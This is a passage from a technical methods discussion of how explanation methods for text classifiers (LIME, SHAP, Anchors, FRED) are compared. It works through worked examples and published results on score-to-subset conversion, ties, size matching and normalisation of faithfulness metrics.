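Ranking by absolute size adds "terrible" to the set and lowers the comprehensiveness score from 0.42 to 0.17, even though the explainer and its scores are unchanged. "Terrible" did influence the prediction, so a reader who wants to know which words mattered may prefer that set. But the set is a poor match for an anchor, because "terrible" is evidence against the label. Signed ranking avoids this problem but discards all evidence against the label. Keeping every token with a positive score also includes words like "the", whose tiny scores could be sampling noise in a real explanation.

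A cut-off has a different weakness because explainers don't put their scores on the same scale. For "Not bad, the soup was good", the equally weighted linear fit gives "good", "not" and "bad" scores of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, while their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A cut-off of 0.2 keeps all three words from the linear fit but only "good" from the Shapley values, so the two explainers appear to disagree although they rank the words identically.

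The sign of a token's score also depends on which label is being explained. If the software always explains "positive", an evaluator must reverse the signs for reviews that the model labels negative before picking the highest-scoring tokens. Lopardo and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments with FRED by using only documents with positive predictions and explaining the positive class.

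None of the four rules checks that the chosen tokens are sufficient. Suppose the classifier that accepts either "not" with "bad" or "very" with "good" is given a review that contains each word once. LIME gives all four words the same score, so the top two depend on how the software breaks ties. Only two of the six possible pairs keep the positive label, so the software may return "not" and "good", which are not sufficient even though all four scores were right.

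### From a subset to scores

The simplest way to turn an anchor into scores is to score its tokens 1 and all others 0. These scores imply that the tokens in the anchor matter equally and that the others don't matter at all, but neither follows from the anchor.

The tokens can be ranked by the order in which the search added them. The first token is usually the one with the highest precision by itself, and each later token is the one that helped most given those already chosen, so its rank depends on them. With beam search, however, the winning set may have grown from a candidate that was only second or third best at the start. The evaluator also has to confirm that the software preserves the search order instead of sorting the tokens by their position in the text.

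A random order avoids inventing a ranking, but then the result of any test that uses the order depends partly on chance.

Scores can also come from counting how often a token appears across many subsets, as in the replacement for Shapley values that Huang and Marques-Silva first proposed. Formal feature attribution, from the same tradition, scores a feature by the share of minimal sufficient subsets that contain it. The soup review has two such subsets, "good" alone and "not" with "bad", so each of the three words scores 1/2. If each subset's 1/2 is instead split equally among its words, "good" still scores 1/2, but "not" and "bad" score 1/4 each.

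| Scores for the soup review | "good" | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for words in the anchor, 0 otherwise | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of minimal subsets containing the word | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One vote per subset, divided among its words | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Counting how often each word appears across all minimal subsets recovers the words that a single anchor omits, but it requires finding all those subsets first. A faster substitute is to run Anchors repeatedly on the same text and count the words it returns, but these counts partly reflect how the search breaks ties. If "good" and "great" are each sufficient and the software picks between them at random, both score near 0.5, even if one has a larger weight in the model.

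The number of anchors a word appears in across a corpus depends partly on how common the word is. Suppose "good" occurs in 100 reviews and in 60 of their anchors, while "superb" occurs in five reviews and in all five of their anchors. "Good" has the higher raw count, 60 against 5, but "superb" has the higher share of the reviews containing the word, 1.0 against 0.6. Both numbers describe a word's role across the corpus, so neither can replace a score for that word in a single review.

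### What ties do to a deletion curve

A deletion curve requires an order for removing tokens, but 1/0 scores leave all of an anchor's tokens tied. Breaking those ties at random can worsen the curve. For example, suppose the confidence is 0.95 and removing the anchor's three tokens lowers it by 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, regardless of order. Removing the most influential token first gives a curve of 0.95, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40, while the average over random orders is 0.95, 0.77, 0.58 and 0.40. The mean height of the curve, where lower is better, is 0.56 for the best order, 0.68 on average for a random order and 0.79 for the worst.

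An explainer that selects the same three tokens and ranks them correctly therefore beats the anchor by 0.12. Averaging over many random orders makes the anchor's result steadier but does not close this gap. The gap disappears if the model needs all three tokens, because then removing any one of them first lowers the confidence.

The tokens outside the anchor are also tied, all at zero, so the evaluator has to decide what the curve does after the last anchor token is removed. It can stop, stay flat or continue with random tokens. Stopping can put Anchors at a disadvantage. Suppose LIME and Anchors remove the same two tokens first, in the same order, and the anchor contains only those two. The confidence goes from 0.95 to 0.55 to 0.25, then to 0.10 for every later removal. The mean height is 0.58 for Anchors, whose curve stops after two removals, and 0.20 for LIME over ten removals. LIME gets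 the better, lower result only because its list is longer.

Lopardo and colleagues ordered tokens "as in the anchor" for their curves and removed only tokens with positive scores, up to 20, so no curve could be longer than its explanation. They tested RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, on 100 restaurant reviews. Anchors and LIME were nearly equal when scored as sets of about the same size. Anchors had a sufficiency score of 0.509 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.538, against 0.527 and 0.528 for LIME. On the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, Anchors scored 0.454 and LIME 0.162. Since the sets were about equally good, much of this gap probably comes from order and length. It is hard to say how much comes from each, because some of the areas reported for other models exceed 1, which is impossible under the published formula, an average of probabilities.

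### Words, positions and word pieces

Converting between scores and subsets also requires deciding what counts as one token. LIME scores distinct words by default, Anchors selects positions, and most language models process word pieces, which may be whole words or fragments.

For "Food is very very very very good!", suppose LIME's top two words are "very" and "good", and the anchor is one "very" plus "good". Both explanations contain two distinct words, but LIME's covers five of the seven word positions and the anchor covers two. If the classifier needs "good" and at least one "very" to assign its label, removing LIME's "very" deletes all four occurrences and changes the label, while removing the anchor's "very" leaves three occurrences and the same label. An evaluator could extend the anchor to every occurrence of "very", but the result would no longer be the subset Anchors selected.

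Word pieces raise a similar problem in the other direction. Suppose a model splits "unimpressive" into "un", "impress" and "ive", and an explainer scores them −0.30, +0.20 and +0.02. Their sum is −0.08, their mean is about −0.03 and the largest in absolute size is −0.30. The evaluator's choice among these determines whether "unimpressive" ranks above or below a word like "slow" with a score of −0.10. Scoring the pieces separately also causes problems. If a test deletes the most influential piece, "un", the review now says "impressive", and the change in the output reflects the reversal of meaning as well as the removal of the piece.

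Unit mismatches may also explain why LIME's subsets covered less text than FRED's in the FRED experiments. Lopardo and colleagues cut LIME's and SHAP's explanations to the number of tokens in FRED's subset. On IMDB reviews with the language model DistilBERT, FRED's and SHAP's subsets covered 38% of the text on average, but LIME's covered only 29%. Lopardo and colleagues don't explain the difference. Counting repeated words once for LIME would produce a gap like this, and so would dropping LIME's negative words after taking the top k.

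### A test on detectors of machine-written text

In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) used a different conversion in almost every test. They explained the predictions of three detectors on 305 answers to questions, about half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Two were RoBERTa models, one trained on ChatGPT answers (99% accurate on these texts) and the other on output from the older GPT-2 (92%). The third, DetectGPT, needs no training on labelled examples and was 74% accurate in the reduced version their resources allowed.

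#### The pointing game

The pointing game tests explanations on documents assembled from random sentences, some human-written and some machine-written. If the detector classifies such a document as machine-written, a good explanation should point to a token from a machine-written sentence. LIME and SHAP score a hit if their highest-scoring token comes from a sentence of the predicted class. Anchors has no highest-scoring token, so Schoenegger and colleagues scored it by the share of the anchor's tokens that come from such sentences. An anchor with three of its four tokens in sentences of the predicted class scores 0.75.

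| Explainer | All detectors | Trained on ChatGPT answers | Trained on GPT-2 output | DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.692 | 0.812 | 0.631 | 0.635 |
| Anchors | 0.589 | 0.681 | 0.492 | 0.596 |
| Random scores | 0.565 | 0.635 | 0.484 | 0.577 |
| LIME | 0.546 | 0.605 | 0.402 | 0.631 |

Averaging over an anchor's tokens gives the expected score of one token picked at random. This is a reasonable way to handle ties, but it compares an anchor's average token with the single top-scoring token from LIME or SHAP. To treat the methods alike, hits could also be averaged over LIME's and SHAP's top tokens, using as many tokens as the anchor contains. SHAP's lead might then shrink, since its top token is presumably more reliable than its fourth. Counting a hit if any token in the anchor qualifies would raise the anchor's score, but it would also favor long anchors.

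The paper reports that SHAP's lead over Anchors and Anchors' lead over random scores are both statistically significant, while LIME is not significantly worse than random. But the binomial tests count whole hits, and an anchor's hits are fractions, so the significance of a lead of only 0.024 depends on how the test handles the fractions. LIME and Anchors also rank in the opposite order on DetectGPT.

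The random scores also test the game's assumption that a detector bases its prediction on which kind of sentence dominates the document. If it does, a random token should come from the predicted kind more than half the time. For the detector trained on GPT-2 output, this happens only 48.4% of the time. The game's definition of a right answer may therefore fit that detector poorly, although SHAP still reached 0.631 on it.

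#### Removing ten tokens

In the removal test, Schoenegger and colleagues masked LIME's and SHAP's tokens from the highest score down and the anchor's tokens in random order. When a document had several valid anchors, they used the one with the most coverage, meaning the one that applies to the largest share of the altered copies. The paper equates this with choosing the highest τ, its symbol for the precision threshold, but the anchor with the most coverage isn't necessarily the most precise.

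They report the change in the detectors' accuracy after ten tokens, separately for predictions that were initially right and initially wrong. Accuracy starts at 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, and there are only two labels, so the change is the share of predictions that flipped. Higher is meant to be better in both columns.

| Tokens masked | Right predictions that flipped | Wrong predictions that flipped |
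|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.2% | 75.1% |
| SHAP | 50.4% | 62.3% |
| LIME | 46.9% | 57.3% |
| Anchors | 28.3% | 100.0% |

Masking random tokens flipped more correct predictions than masking the tokens picked by any explainer, and more incorrect predictions than masking those picked by LIME or SHAP. This is probably because masking disturbs these detectors whichever words are masked. Ten tokens are a sizable part of a 50- to 150-word text, and a detector that relies on coherence may react to the gaps themselves. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that the test relies on classifiers behaving predictably on partial text.

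The detectors' error counts fit this explanation. One of the two labels accounts for 442 of the 810 correct predictions and 88 of the 105 wrong ones. If masking pushed every text towards the other label, 55% of the correct predictions and 84% of the wrong ones would flip, whichever words were masked. The random baseline's flip rates are close to these, at 51% and 75%. High flip rates could therefore arise with no information about which words matter, though the match does not prove that masking works this way on each detector.

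Anchors' 28.3% is therefore hard to interpret. An anchor can have fewer than ten tokens, and the result depends on whether the average includes documents whose anchor has run out. If it does, Anchors masked less text than its rivals and caused fewer flips for that reason alone. If it doesn't, the 28.3% covers a different group of documents from its rivals' results.

The same question applies even more to the 100% on wrong predictions. Only a document with an anchor of at least ten tokens can lose ten anchor tokens, and the written results give no count of these documents. There were at most 105, including 78 from DetectGPT, and there could be very few if documents with shorter anchors were dropped. At the random baseline's rate of 75.1%, a set of five documents would all flip by chance 24% of the time, and a set of ten 6% of the time. Documents with long anchors are also likely to be the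 ones whose labels change easily, because the search kept adding tokens after smaller sets had failed to hold the label. DetectGPT is not deterministic, so its label can change even when nothing is masked.

In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, Schoenegger (2024) concedes that this setup is arguably not well suited to comparing Anchors with methods that score every token, and that there were too few wrong predictions to learn more from them. Schoenegger suggests trying every possible removal from the anchor and keeping the one that changes accuracy most. A ten-token anchor has 1,023 possible removals, so this would take about 15 minutes per document at DetectGPT's speed of 0.9 seconds per text. It would also favour Anchors, because the best removal is picked after seeing the results, whereas the order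 of removal for LIME and SHAP is fixed beforehand.

#### Stability with 1/0 scores

Schoenegger and colleagues measured how much explanations vary between runs by explaining each document five times and calculating Krippendorff's alpha, an index of agreement that is 1 for identical scores and about 0 for agreement by chance. They gave a score of 1 to tokens in the anchor and 0 to the rest. Alpha was 0.695 for SHAP, 0.160 for Anchors and 0.136 for LIME. When they compared explanations of slightly altered copies of a document, alpha was 0.596 for SHAP, 0.394 for LIME and 0.210 for Anchors.

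The 1/0 coding heavily penalizes disagreement between short anchors. Suppose that in a 50-token review "good" and "great" are each sufficient, and one run of Anchors returns "good" while another returns "great". Alpha is about −0.01, although both anchors are correct. If one LIME run scores "good" 0.41 and "great" 0.40, and another swaps those scores, alpha is almost 1. Coding LIME's top word as 1 and everything else as 0 would lower its alpha to −0.01 too. The coding can also favor Anchors, because two runs that return the same anchor agree perfectly, while two LIME runs that select the same words with different weights do not.

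In the last pair of tests, a language model rewrites the ending of a document until the detector's label changes. An explainer passes one test if it gives the new ending a higher average importance than the unchanged beginning, and the other if it gives the new ending a higher average importance than the old one. SHAP passed the two tests 77% and 80% of the time and Anchors 29% and 51%, while random scores passed each about 50% of the time. The paper's summary and its per-detector results label the two tests in opposite ways, so it is unclear which one Anchors passed 29% of the time.

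For either test, 50% is the wrong baseline for a short anchor. If tokens in the anchor score 1 and all others score 0, a passage's average importance is the share of its tokens that belong to the anchor. Suppose the new ending makes up 25 of a document's 100 tokens. A randomly chosen one-token anchor gives the ending the higher average 25% of the time, a three-token anchor 58% and a four-token anchor 26%. The last figure is low because one token in the ending and three in the beginning give both passages an average of 0.04, and a tie counts as a failure. When the test compares the old and new endings, a short anchor may leave both averages at zero, which also counts as a failure. A fair baseline would use random anchors of the same lengths as the real ones.

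### Single tokens, pairs and spans

Explainers that score combinations of tokens pose a related conversion problem. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans (runs of neighbouring words). Its tasks involve two texts, such as the contradictory descriptions "A man playing guitar on stage" and "A man playing banjo on the floor". A pair explainer can score "guitar" and "banjo" together, while a token explainer has to score them separately.

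The top-ranked item in these explanations can contain one token, two tokens or more. Sun and colleagues therefore pooled the tokens from the top-ranked items, counted each token once and cut the three kinds of explanation to the same number of tokens. They used a random selection of similar size as the baseline. The token counts can't always match exactly, because pairs that share no tokens add two tokens at a time and so can't total five.

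Pooling token pairs into a single set discards which tokens were paired. The pairs "guitar"–"banjo" and "stage"–"floor" give the same four tokens as "guitar"–"stage" and "banjo"–"floor", though only the first two pairs connect the words that conflict. Sun and colleagues partly addressed this by also comparing pairs and spans with human annotations of interactions, which can't be done with single-token explanations.

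They applied three explanation techniques of each kind to two language models, BERT and BART, on two datasets. Single-token explanations did better on comprehensiveness, and span explanations did better on sufficiency. This may be partly because a pair of spans keeps neighbouring words together, so the model receives readable fragments when everything else is removed, whereas the top single tokens can be scattered across both texts.

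The framework did not include Anchors, and adding it would require further conversions. Sun and colleagues averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over sets of top-ranked items of many sizes, but an anchor provides a set of only one size. They also measured how concentrated an explanation is by dividing each score's absolute value by the total and taking the entropy. They treated explanations with lower entropy as easier to understand. Four tokens with scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94. If tokens in an anchor are coded as 1 and all others as 0, a four-token anchor has an entropy of 1.39, the highest possible for four tokens, because the coding gives them equal scores.

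## Matching the number of tokens

After turning LIME's scores into a set of words, an evaluator must decide how many words to include. Removing more tokens usually lowers the model's confidence further, whichever explainer chose them. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), which removes a chosen fraction of the words, notes that comprehensiveness naturally rises with that fraction and the sufficiency score naturally falls. Both changes count as improvements, so the larger set has an advantage on both metrics.

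Suppose that for the review with the terrible parking and the great, fresh and warm soup, Anchors returns only "great", while the evaluator takes LIME's top three words, "great", "fresh" and "warm". Comprehensiveness is 0.25 for the anchor and 0.42 for LIME, and sufficiency is −0.10 for the anchor and −0.27 for LIME. LIME scores better on both, although its top word is also "great" and the two explanations would be identical if the evaluator took only that word.

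### Choosing k

The most direct remedy is to keep only as many of LIME's and SHAP's top tokens in each document as the anchor contains. Lopardo and Garreau did this for their ℓ-index because an evaluator can't set an anchor's size in advance. This method leaves the anchor unchanged and shortens only the rankings, which have no natural length. But it tests very little of each ranking. If most anchors contain one token, the comparison mainly tests LIME's top word, however poor the second to tenth words are. The evaluator also has to raise LIME's default cap of ten words for documents whose anchors are longer than that.

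Using one k for all documents makes sense when the explanation has a fixed format. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which list the principal reasons for the decision. One bank's proposed procedure compares notices of a fixed length. A fixed k doesn't suit Anchors, however. In the "not bad" example, the anchor needs both words, and cutting it to one lowers its precision from 1 to 0.5. Padding a short anchor up to k adds tokens that weren't in the anchor, and keeping only the documents whose anchors have k tokens changes the sample.

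A third method can also supply k. When Sun and colleagues matched tokens, pairs and spans, they took k for each text from the number of distinct tokens in the top-ranked span pairs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps this scheme. k then depends on how the third method works and how it is configured, so the choice isn't neutral even when that method isn't being compared. The FRED experiments below show how much this can matter.

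Tests that compare only attribution scores commonly take the same percentage of tokens from every text. Taking 10% means one token from a ten-token tweet and 23 from a 230-token film review. The evaluator can't set this percentage for Anchors, because an anchor's length depends on how easily the label changes. A 230-token review may have a one-token anchor.

The most informative option is to plot a curve of LIME's scores for its top one, two, three and more tokens, with the anchor as a single point at its own size. Suppose LIME's comprehensiveness on a review is 0.30, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.55 for one to four tokens, and a three-token anchor scores 0.45. The anchor is 0.07 below LIME's curve at three tokens. Adding a curve for SHAP also shows whether LIME's lead over SHAP holds at every number of tokens or only at the one the evaluator picked.

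Existing software covers only part of this. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmarking library with two measures based on full curves, but all eight of its explainers assign scores, and Anchors isn't among them. Alibi stores the partial anchors its search passed through, with the precision of each. A three-token anchor therefore comes with a one-token and a two-token predecessor, which an evaluator could plot as further points. However, these are steps towards a three-token answer, and neither had reached the precision threshold.

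Some comparisons use explanations of different sizes. *ProfileXAI* (2025), which works with tabular data such as heart-disease records, reports four or five features for LIME and about eight for SHAP, and recommends Anchors when brevity matters most. Reporting brevity as a separate merit is reasonable, but if the quality scores come from sets of different sizes, they already partly reflect length.

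### Why equal average size is not enough

Suppose anchors average five tokens, so an evaluator uses five tokens from LIME in every document. The comparison can still be badly skewed, even though the averages match.

In a hypothetical example, the comprehensiveness score after removing k tokens is 1 − 0.7^k in every document for both explainers. Each further token therefore removes 30% of the remaining confidence, and the two explainers are equally good at every size. The example has two documents, with anchors of one and nine tokens.

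| | First document | Second document | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor's size | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Anchor's comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| LIME with k = 5 in both | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| LIME with the anchor's size in each | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

LIME gains 0.20 only because its ten tokens are split evenly between the two documents. The first few tokens in each document add the most to the score, so LIME's four extra tokens in the first document raise its average far more than the four missing tokens in the second lower it. If the sufficiency score is 0.7^k for k tokens, where lower is better, it also favors the even split, which averages 0.17 compared with 0.37 for the uneven split.

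The bias can go the other way. Some reviews contain so many positive words that removing the first few doesn't change the model's confidence. Suppose the confidence stays the same until the seventh token is removed, then drops by 0.9. Removing five tokens from every document gives an average drop of 0, while removing one token from half the documents and nine from the other half gives an average drop of 0.45.

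A graph can introduce the same error. If the evaluator averages LIME's curves over all documents and plots Anchors at its mean size and mean score, the Anchors point in the first example is at five tokens and 0.63, well under LIME's 0.83. A reader would conclude that LIME picks better words. To avoid this, the evaluator should subtract the anchor's score from LIME's score at the same size within each document, then average the differences.

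### A random subset of the same size

Matching the number of tokens shows which explainer did better, but judging whether either did well also requires a baseline of randomly chosen tokens. In the experiments on detectors of machine-written text, masking ten random tokens flipped about half of the correct predictions, so an explainer whose ten tokens flipped about half would be doing no better than random selection.

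Suppose a nine-token explanation has a comprehensiveness score of 0.45, and random sets of nine tokens from the same text average 0.40. A one-token anchor scores 0.20, and a random token scores 0.04. The longer explanation scores higher, but it is only 0.05 above the score for random tokens, compared with 0.16 for the anchor.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't make scores for sets of different sizes comparable. As k approaches the length of the text, a random set and a well-chosen set become nearly the same, so the margin over chance shrinks to zero. Subtraction can therefore replace the raw scores' bias toward large sets with a bias toward small ones. The baseline is most useful after the evaluator has matched the sizes.

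The random baseline also has to match the size of the explanation in each document. Sun and colleagues set the size of their random selection to the average number of tokens over the whole dataset, while the explanations varied in size from text to text. If scores rise quickly for the first few tokens and then level off, as in the table above, using the average size makes the baseline too strong. They found that explanations based on pairs and spans struggled to beat random tokens on sufficiency in a fact-checking dataset, and they attributed this to its longer texts. The baseline may also be part of the reason, but their results don't show how much it contributed.

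### The FRED experiments

Lopardo and colleagues tested FRED, LIME, SHAP and Anchors on four datasets and several models, and reported the average share of the text in each method's explanations alongside its scores. They ran FRED with words masked (FRED-mask) and with words replaced by ones of opposite sentiment (FRED-pos). For each document, they cut the LIME and SHAP explanations to the size of FRED-pos's subset, but left Anchors and FRED-mask at their own sizes.

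#### A setting in FRED decides whether SHAP beats Anchors

They also ran FRED with two settings of p, the probability that it alters each token. The setting doesn't change how LIME, SHAP or Anchors work, but it changes how many tokens FRED-pos returns, and LIME and SHAP must return the same number. The decision tree results therefore test the effect of the number of tokens, because the same LIME and SHAP rankings are cut off at two different lengths.

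| Decision tree | Share of text, LIME and SHAP | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | Share of text, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, p = 0.1 | 13.7% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 11.1% |
| Restaurants, p = 0.5 | 11.3% | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 11.1% |
| Yelp, p = 0.1 | 4.1% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 2.8% |
| Yelp, p = 0.5 | 3.0% | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 2.8% |

The three middle columns give comprehensiveness, where higher is better. On Yelp, LIME leads Anchors by 0.23 in one row and by 0.02 in the next, while SHAP goes from 0.17 ahead of Anchors to 0.01 behind. SHAP also goes from ahead to behind on the restaurant reviews. Almost all of the two scoring methods' apparent advantage disappears once their sets are about as long as the anchors, and the only thing that changed was a setting in a different explainer.

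LIME's sufficiency scores stayed at 0.02 on the restaurant reviews and 0.20 on Yelp. This is probably because when one word is enough for a decision tree to return "positive", keeping a second adds nothing, but when a review contains two such words, both must be removed to change the label. A larger set can therefore improve one metric a lot without improving the other.

#### A model that hardly reads the reviews

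The sizes differ most for the language model DistilBERT on IMDb film reviews. The next table shows these results alongside those for RoBERTa on the same dataset.

| IMDb | Share of text | Sufficiency score | Comprehensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT: FRED-mask | 38.7% | −0.002 | 0.020 |
| DistilBERT: LIME | 29.2% | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| DistilBERT: SHAP | 38.1% | 0.000 | 0.016 |
| DistilBERT: Anchors | 3.9% | 0.020 | 0.003 |
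| RoBERTa: FRED-mask | 6.9% | 0.201 | 0.249 |
| RoBERTa: FRED-pos | 3.8% | 0.454 | 0.209 |
| RoBERTa: LIME | 3.8% | 0.348 | 0.219 |
| RoBERTa: SHAP | 3.8% | 0.621 | 0.149 |
| RoBERTa: Anchors | 3.7% | 0.463 | 0.228 |

On DistilBERT, Anchors looks far worse than the others, but it removed about a tenth as much text as SHAP. The shares of text removed also suggest that the experiment used short reviews. If FRED's default limit of ten tokens is about 38% of a text, the text has only about 26 tokens, while IMDb reviews average about 230. Lopardo and colleagues describe their sample as the first 100 positively classified documents "ranked by length", which must mean the shortest ones, unless they raised FRED's limit. An anchor covering 3.9% of a 26-token text is a single token.

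Dividing comprehensiveness by the number of tokens gives a drop in confidence per token of 0.003 for Anchors (one token), about 0.0025 for LIME (seven or eight tokens) and about 0.0016 for SHAP (ten tokens). Rounding alone could account for the gap between Anchors and LIME. This correction is crude because the first tokens in a ranking should matter more than the later ones, but it shows that the number of tokens could explain all of Anchors' deficit in comprehensiveness. It can't explain why LIME scored higher than SHAP with fewer tokens, though the mismatch between distinct words and positions might.

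These results are weak evidence about the explainers because the model could not do the task. The DistilBERT model in the experiment had not been trained on IMDb reviews, and its accuracy on them was 0.500, the same as guessing. Its confidence hardly depended on the text. Keeping only the anchor and masking the other 96% of the review lowered confidence by only 0.020.

On a model like this, Anchors is pushed towards very small subsets and FRED towards very large ones. Anchors can stop at one token because the label hardly ever changes. No set of tokens lowers the average confidence by the 15% that FRED requires, so its search probably ran to the ten-token limit and returned the best set it had found. LIME and SHAP then took their number of tokens from this failed search. On the restaurant reviews, where the same model also had 50% accuracy, FRED-mask returned 70% of the text on average at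 p = 0.5, compared with 13% for Anchors.

#### What remains when sizes agree

RoBERTa classified 95% of the IMDb reviews correctly, so its results are more informative. FRED-mask has the best scores on both metrics, but its sets cover nearly twice as much text as the others. That would be roughly two tokens instead of one if these reviews were equally short. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that FRED-mask needs more tokens than FRED-pos. Without scores for LIME's top two words, it is unclear how much of FRED-mask's lead comes from choosing better words.

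On the restaurant reviews, a few extra tokens raised FRED-mask's comprehensiveness score on RoBERTa substantially. At p = 0.5, its sets covered 12.7% of the text and scored 0.548, while at p = 0.1 they covered 15.8% and scored 0.766. The reviews are about eight words long, so this is an extra token in roughly one review in four. The gain is probably so large because FRED adds a second token only when removing the first hasn't lowered the confidence enough. LIME, cut to FRED-pos's 13.0%, scored 0.538. FRED-mask's lead over LIME at p = 0.1 therefore comes partly from selecting more tokens and partly from adding them in reviews where one token wasn't enough.

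Among the methods whose explanations cover 3.7% or 3.8% of the IMDb texts, Anchors has the highest comprehensiveness and LIME the best sufficiency score. The comprehensiveness scores of Anchors, LIME and FRED-pos are within 0.02 of one another, a gap that chance could easily produce with 100 reviews. On the restaurant reviews at p = 0.5, where Anchors covers 12.6% of the text and LIME 12.7%, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5. This is close to the maximum for scores between 0 and 1, so removing the chosen word must have either removed nearly all of the model's confidence or left it almost unchanged. Anchors' lead of 0.538 to 0.528 is therefore equivalent to a different result on about one review in a hundred.

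SHAP's results are still weak when the number of tokens is matched. On RoBERTa, the number of tokens can't explain the gaps between SHAP and LIME, because both had the same number. SHAP's comprehensiveness on the restaurant reviews was 0.323, compared with 0.528 for LIME, and its sufficiency score on IMDb was 0.621, compared with 0.348 for LIME.

Anchors has this kind of deficit in hate speech detection on tweets. With a random forest, all the explanations covered 10.8% of the text, but the comprehensiveness score was 0.281 for Anchors and about 0.38 for LIME and SHAP. The identical coverage suggests that every method returned one token per tweet, so the sizes probably matched on each tweet as well as on average. Repeated runs of Anchors on the same tweet had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.49. If the anchors were single tokens, about half of the repeats returned a different word. Ties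 between equally short anchors, as with the logistic models, could explain both the variation and the lower score.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that Anchors does well on short documents but selects too few tokens on longer ones, and that FRED's advantage grows with document length. Their IMDb results only weakly support this. The reviews they used were probably among the shortest in the dataset, and one of the two language models gave outputs that did not depend on them. On the other model, Anchors matched LIME and FRED-pos on comprehensiveness when the explanations had the same number of tokens.

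### Empty anchors, huge anchors and short rankings

Matching sizes within each document causes problems at both extremes of size. If an anchor is empty and LIME also gets zero tokens, both explainers remove nothing, so both have a comprehensiveness score of 0. They also tie on sufficiency, because both keep nothing. Measures of overlap such as Jaccard similarity become 0 divided by 0. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by defining an anchor as non-empty, but a program that compares real outputs has to handle these documents.

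At the other extreme, the anchor contains most of the text. Seldon, the company behind Alibi, lists both empty and very long anchors as expected behavior in its FAQ. It says long anchors can occur when the input is close to the decision boundary, where small changes alter the label. If the anchor is the whole text, LIME's set of the same size is too, and the two explainers tie again. If the anchor has nine of ten tokens, any other set of nine shares at least eight of them, so even a random choice has a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8. High similarity on such documents is therefore not evidence that the explainers agree.

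Dropping these documents can reverse the result. Suppose 40 of 100 reviews have empty anchors. On the other 60, Anchors averages a comprehensiveness score of 0.50 and LIME averages 0.45. On the 40 with empty anchors, LIME's top three words average 0.10. The table shows the overall averages under three policies.

| Reviews with empty anchors | Anchors | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.50 | 0.45 |
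| Kept, LIME also gets no tokens | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Kept, LIME gets three tokens | 0.30 | 0.31 |

LIME wins only in the last row, where it has tokens and Anchors has none. The first two rows have the same winner, but dropping the reviews with empty or huge anchors makes the lead larger. Labels are hardest to change in reviews with empty anchors and often easiest to change in reviews with huge ones, so without both groups the result applies only to the predictions in between. An evaluator who drops these reviews should report how many there were and give the averages with and without them.

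Forcing Anchors to return at least one token keeps every document in the comparison. The natural choice is the token with the highest precision, but if masking almost never changes the label, nearly every token has a precision close to 1. The selection then depends on sampling noise, and a random token might score as well.

For LIME and SHAP, a larger set stops being an advantage once k exceeds the number of tokens with positive scores. The parking review has four such words, "great", "fresh", "warm" and "the", and removing them gives a comprehensiveness score of 0.43. The next seven words have a score of zero, so comprehensiveness stays at 0.43 up to k = 11. The twelfth and thirteenth words, "slow" and "terrible", count against the positive label. Removing them raises the model's confidence in that label again, so comprehensiveness falls to 0.35 and then to 0.15.

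If the anchor in such a document has twelve tokens, the evaluator can stop at LIME's four positive words, add neutral words, or add both neutral and negative words. Stopping at four keeps only the words that LIME scored as supporting the label, but leaves the sizes unequal. Adding neutral words doesn't change the result in this example, but a real model may react to their removal. Adding "slow" penalizes LIME for a word that it correctly marked as evidence against the label. Stopping at four and recording the shortfall seems best, since readers can then see in how many documents the sizes didn't match.

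### Normalised scores don't correct for length

Several recent papers normalise faithfulness scores, which seems to avoid the problem of size. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), a study of models that classify the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights, uses a fully masked text as its baseline, following earlier work by Carton and colleagues. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.95 on the full text and 0.55 on the masked one, so masking everything removes 0.40. If removing the explanation lowers the confidence by 0.30, the normalised comprehensiveness is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If keeping only the explanation lowers it by 0.10, the explanation preserves 0.30 of the 0.40, and the normalised sufficiency is also 0.75. Unlike the unnormalised score, normalised sufficiency is better when it is higher.

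Dividing a score by the range of confidence makes scores comparable across documents and models with different ranges. It doesn't correct for the length of the explanation, because the denominator is the same for a one-token and a nine-token explanation of the same prediction. With DistilBERT on IMDb, a range of about 0.020 would turn Anchors' 0.003 into 0.15 and LIME's 0.019 into 0.95. LIME's score would still be about six times as high, and its set would still contain seven or eight times as many tokens, even though the gap looks larger.

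*Normalized AOPC* (2024) addresses a similar problem for the average drop in a model's confidence as tokens are removed one by one. The highest and lowest values this average can reach depend on the model, so comparing raw values across models can mislead. The paper rescales the average between each model's own limits. This rescaling is designed to preserve comparisons between attribution methods on a single model, so it can't remove any advantage a method gets from deleting more text.

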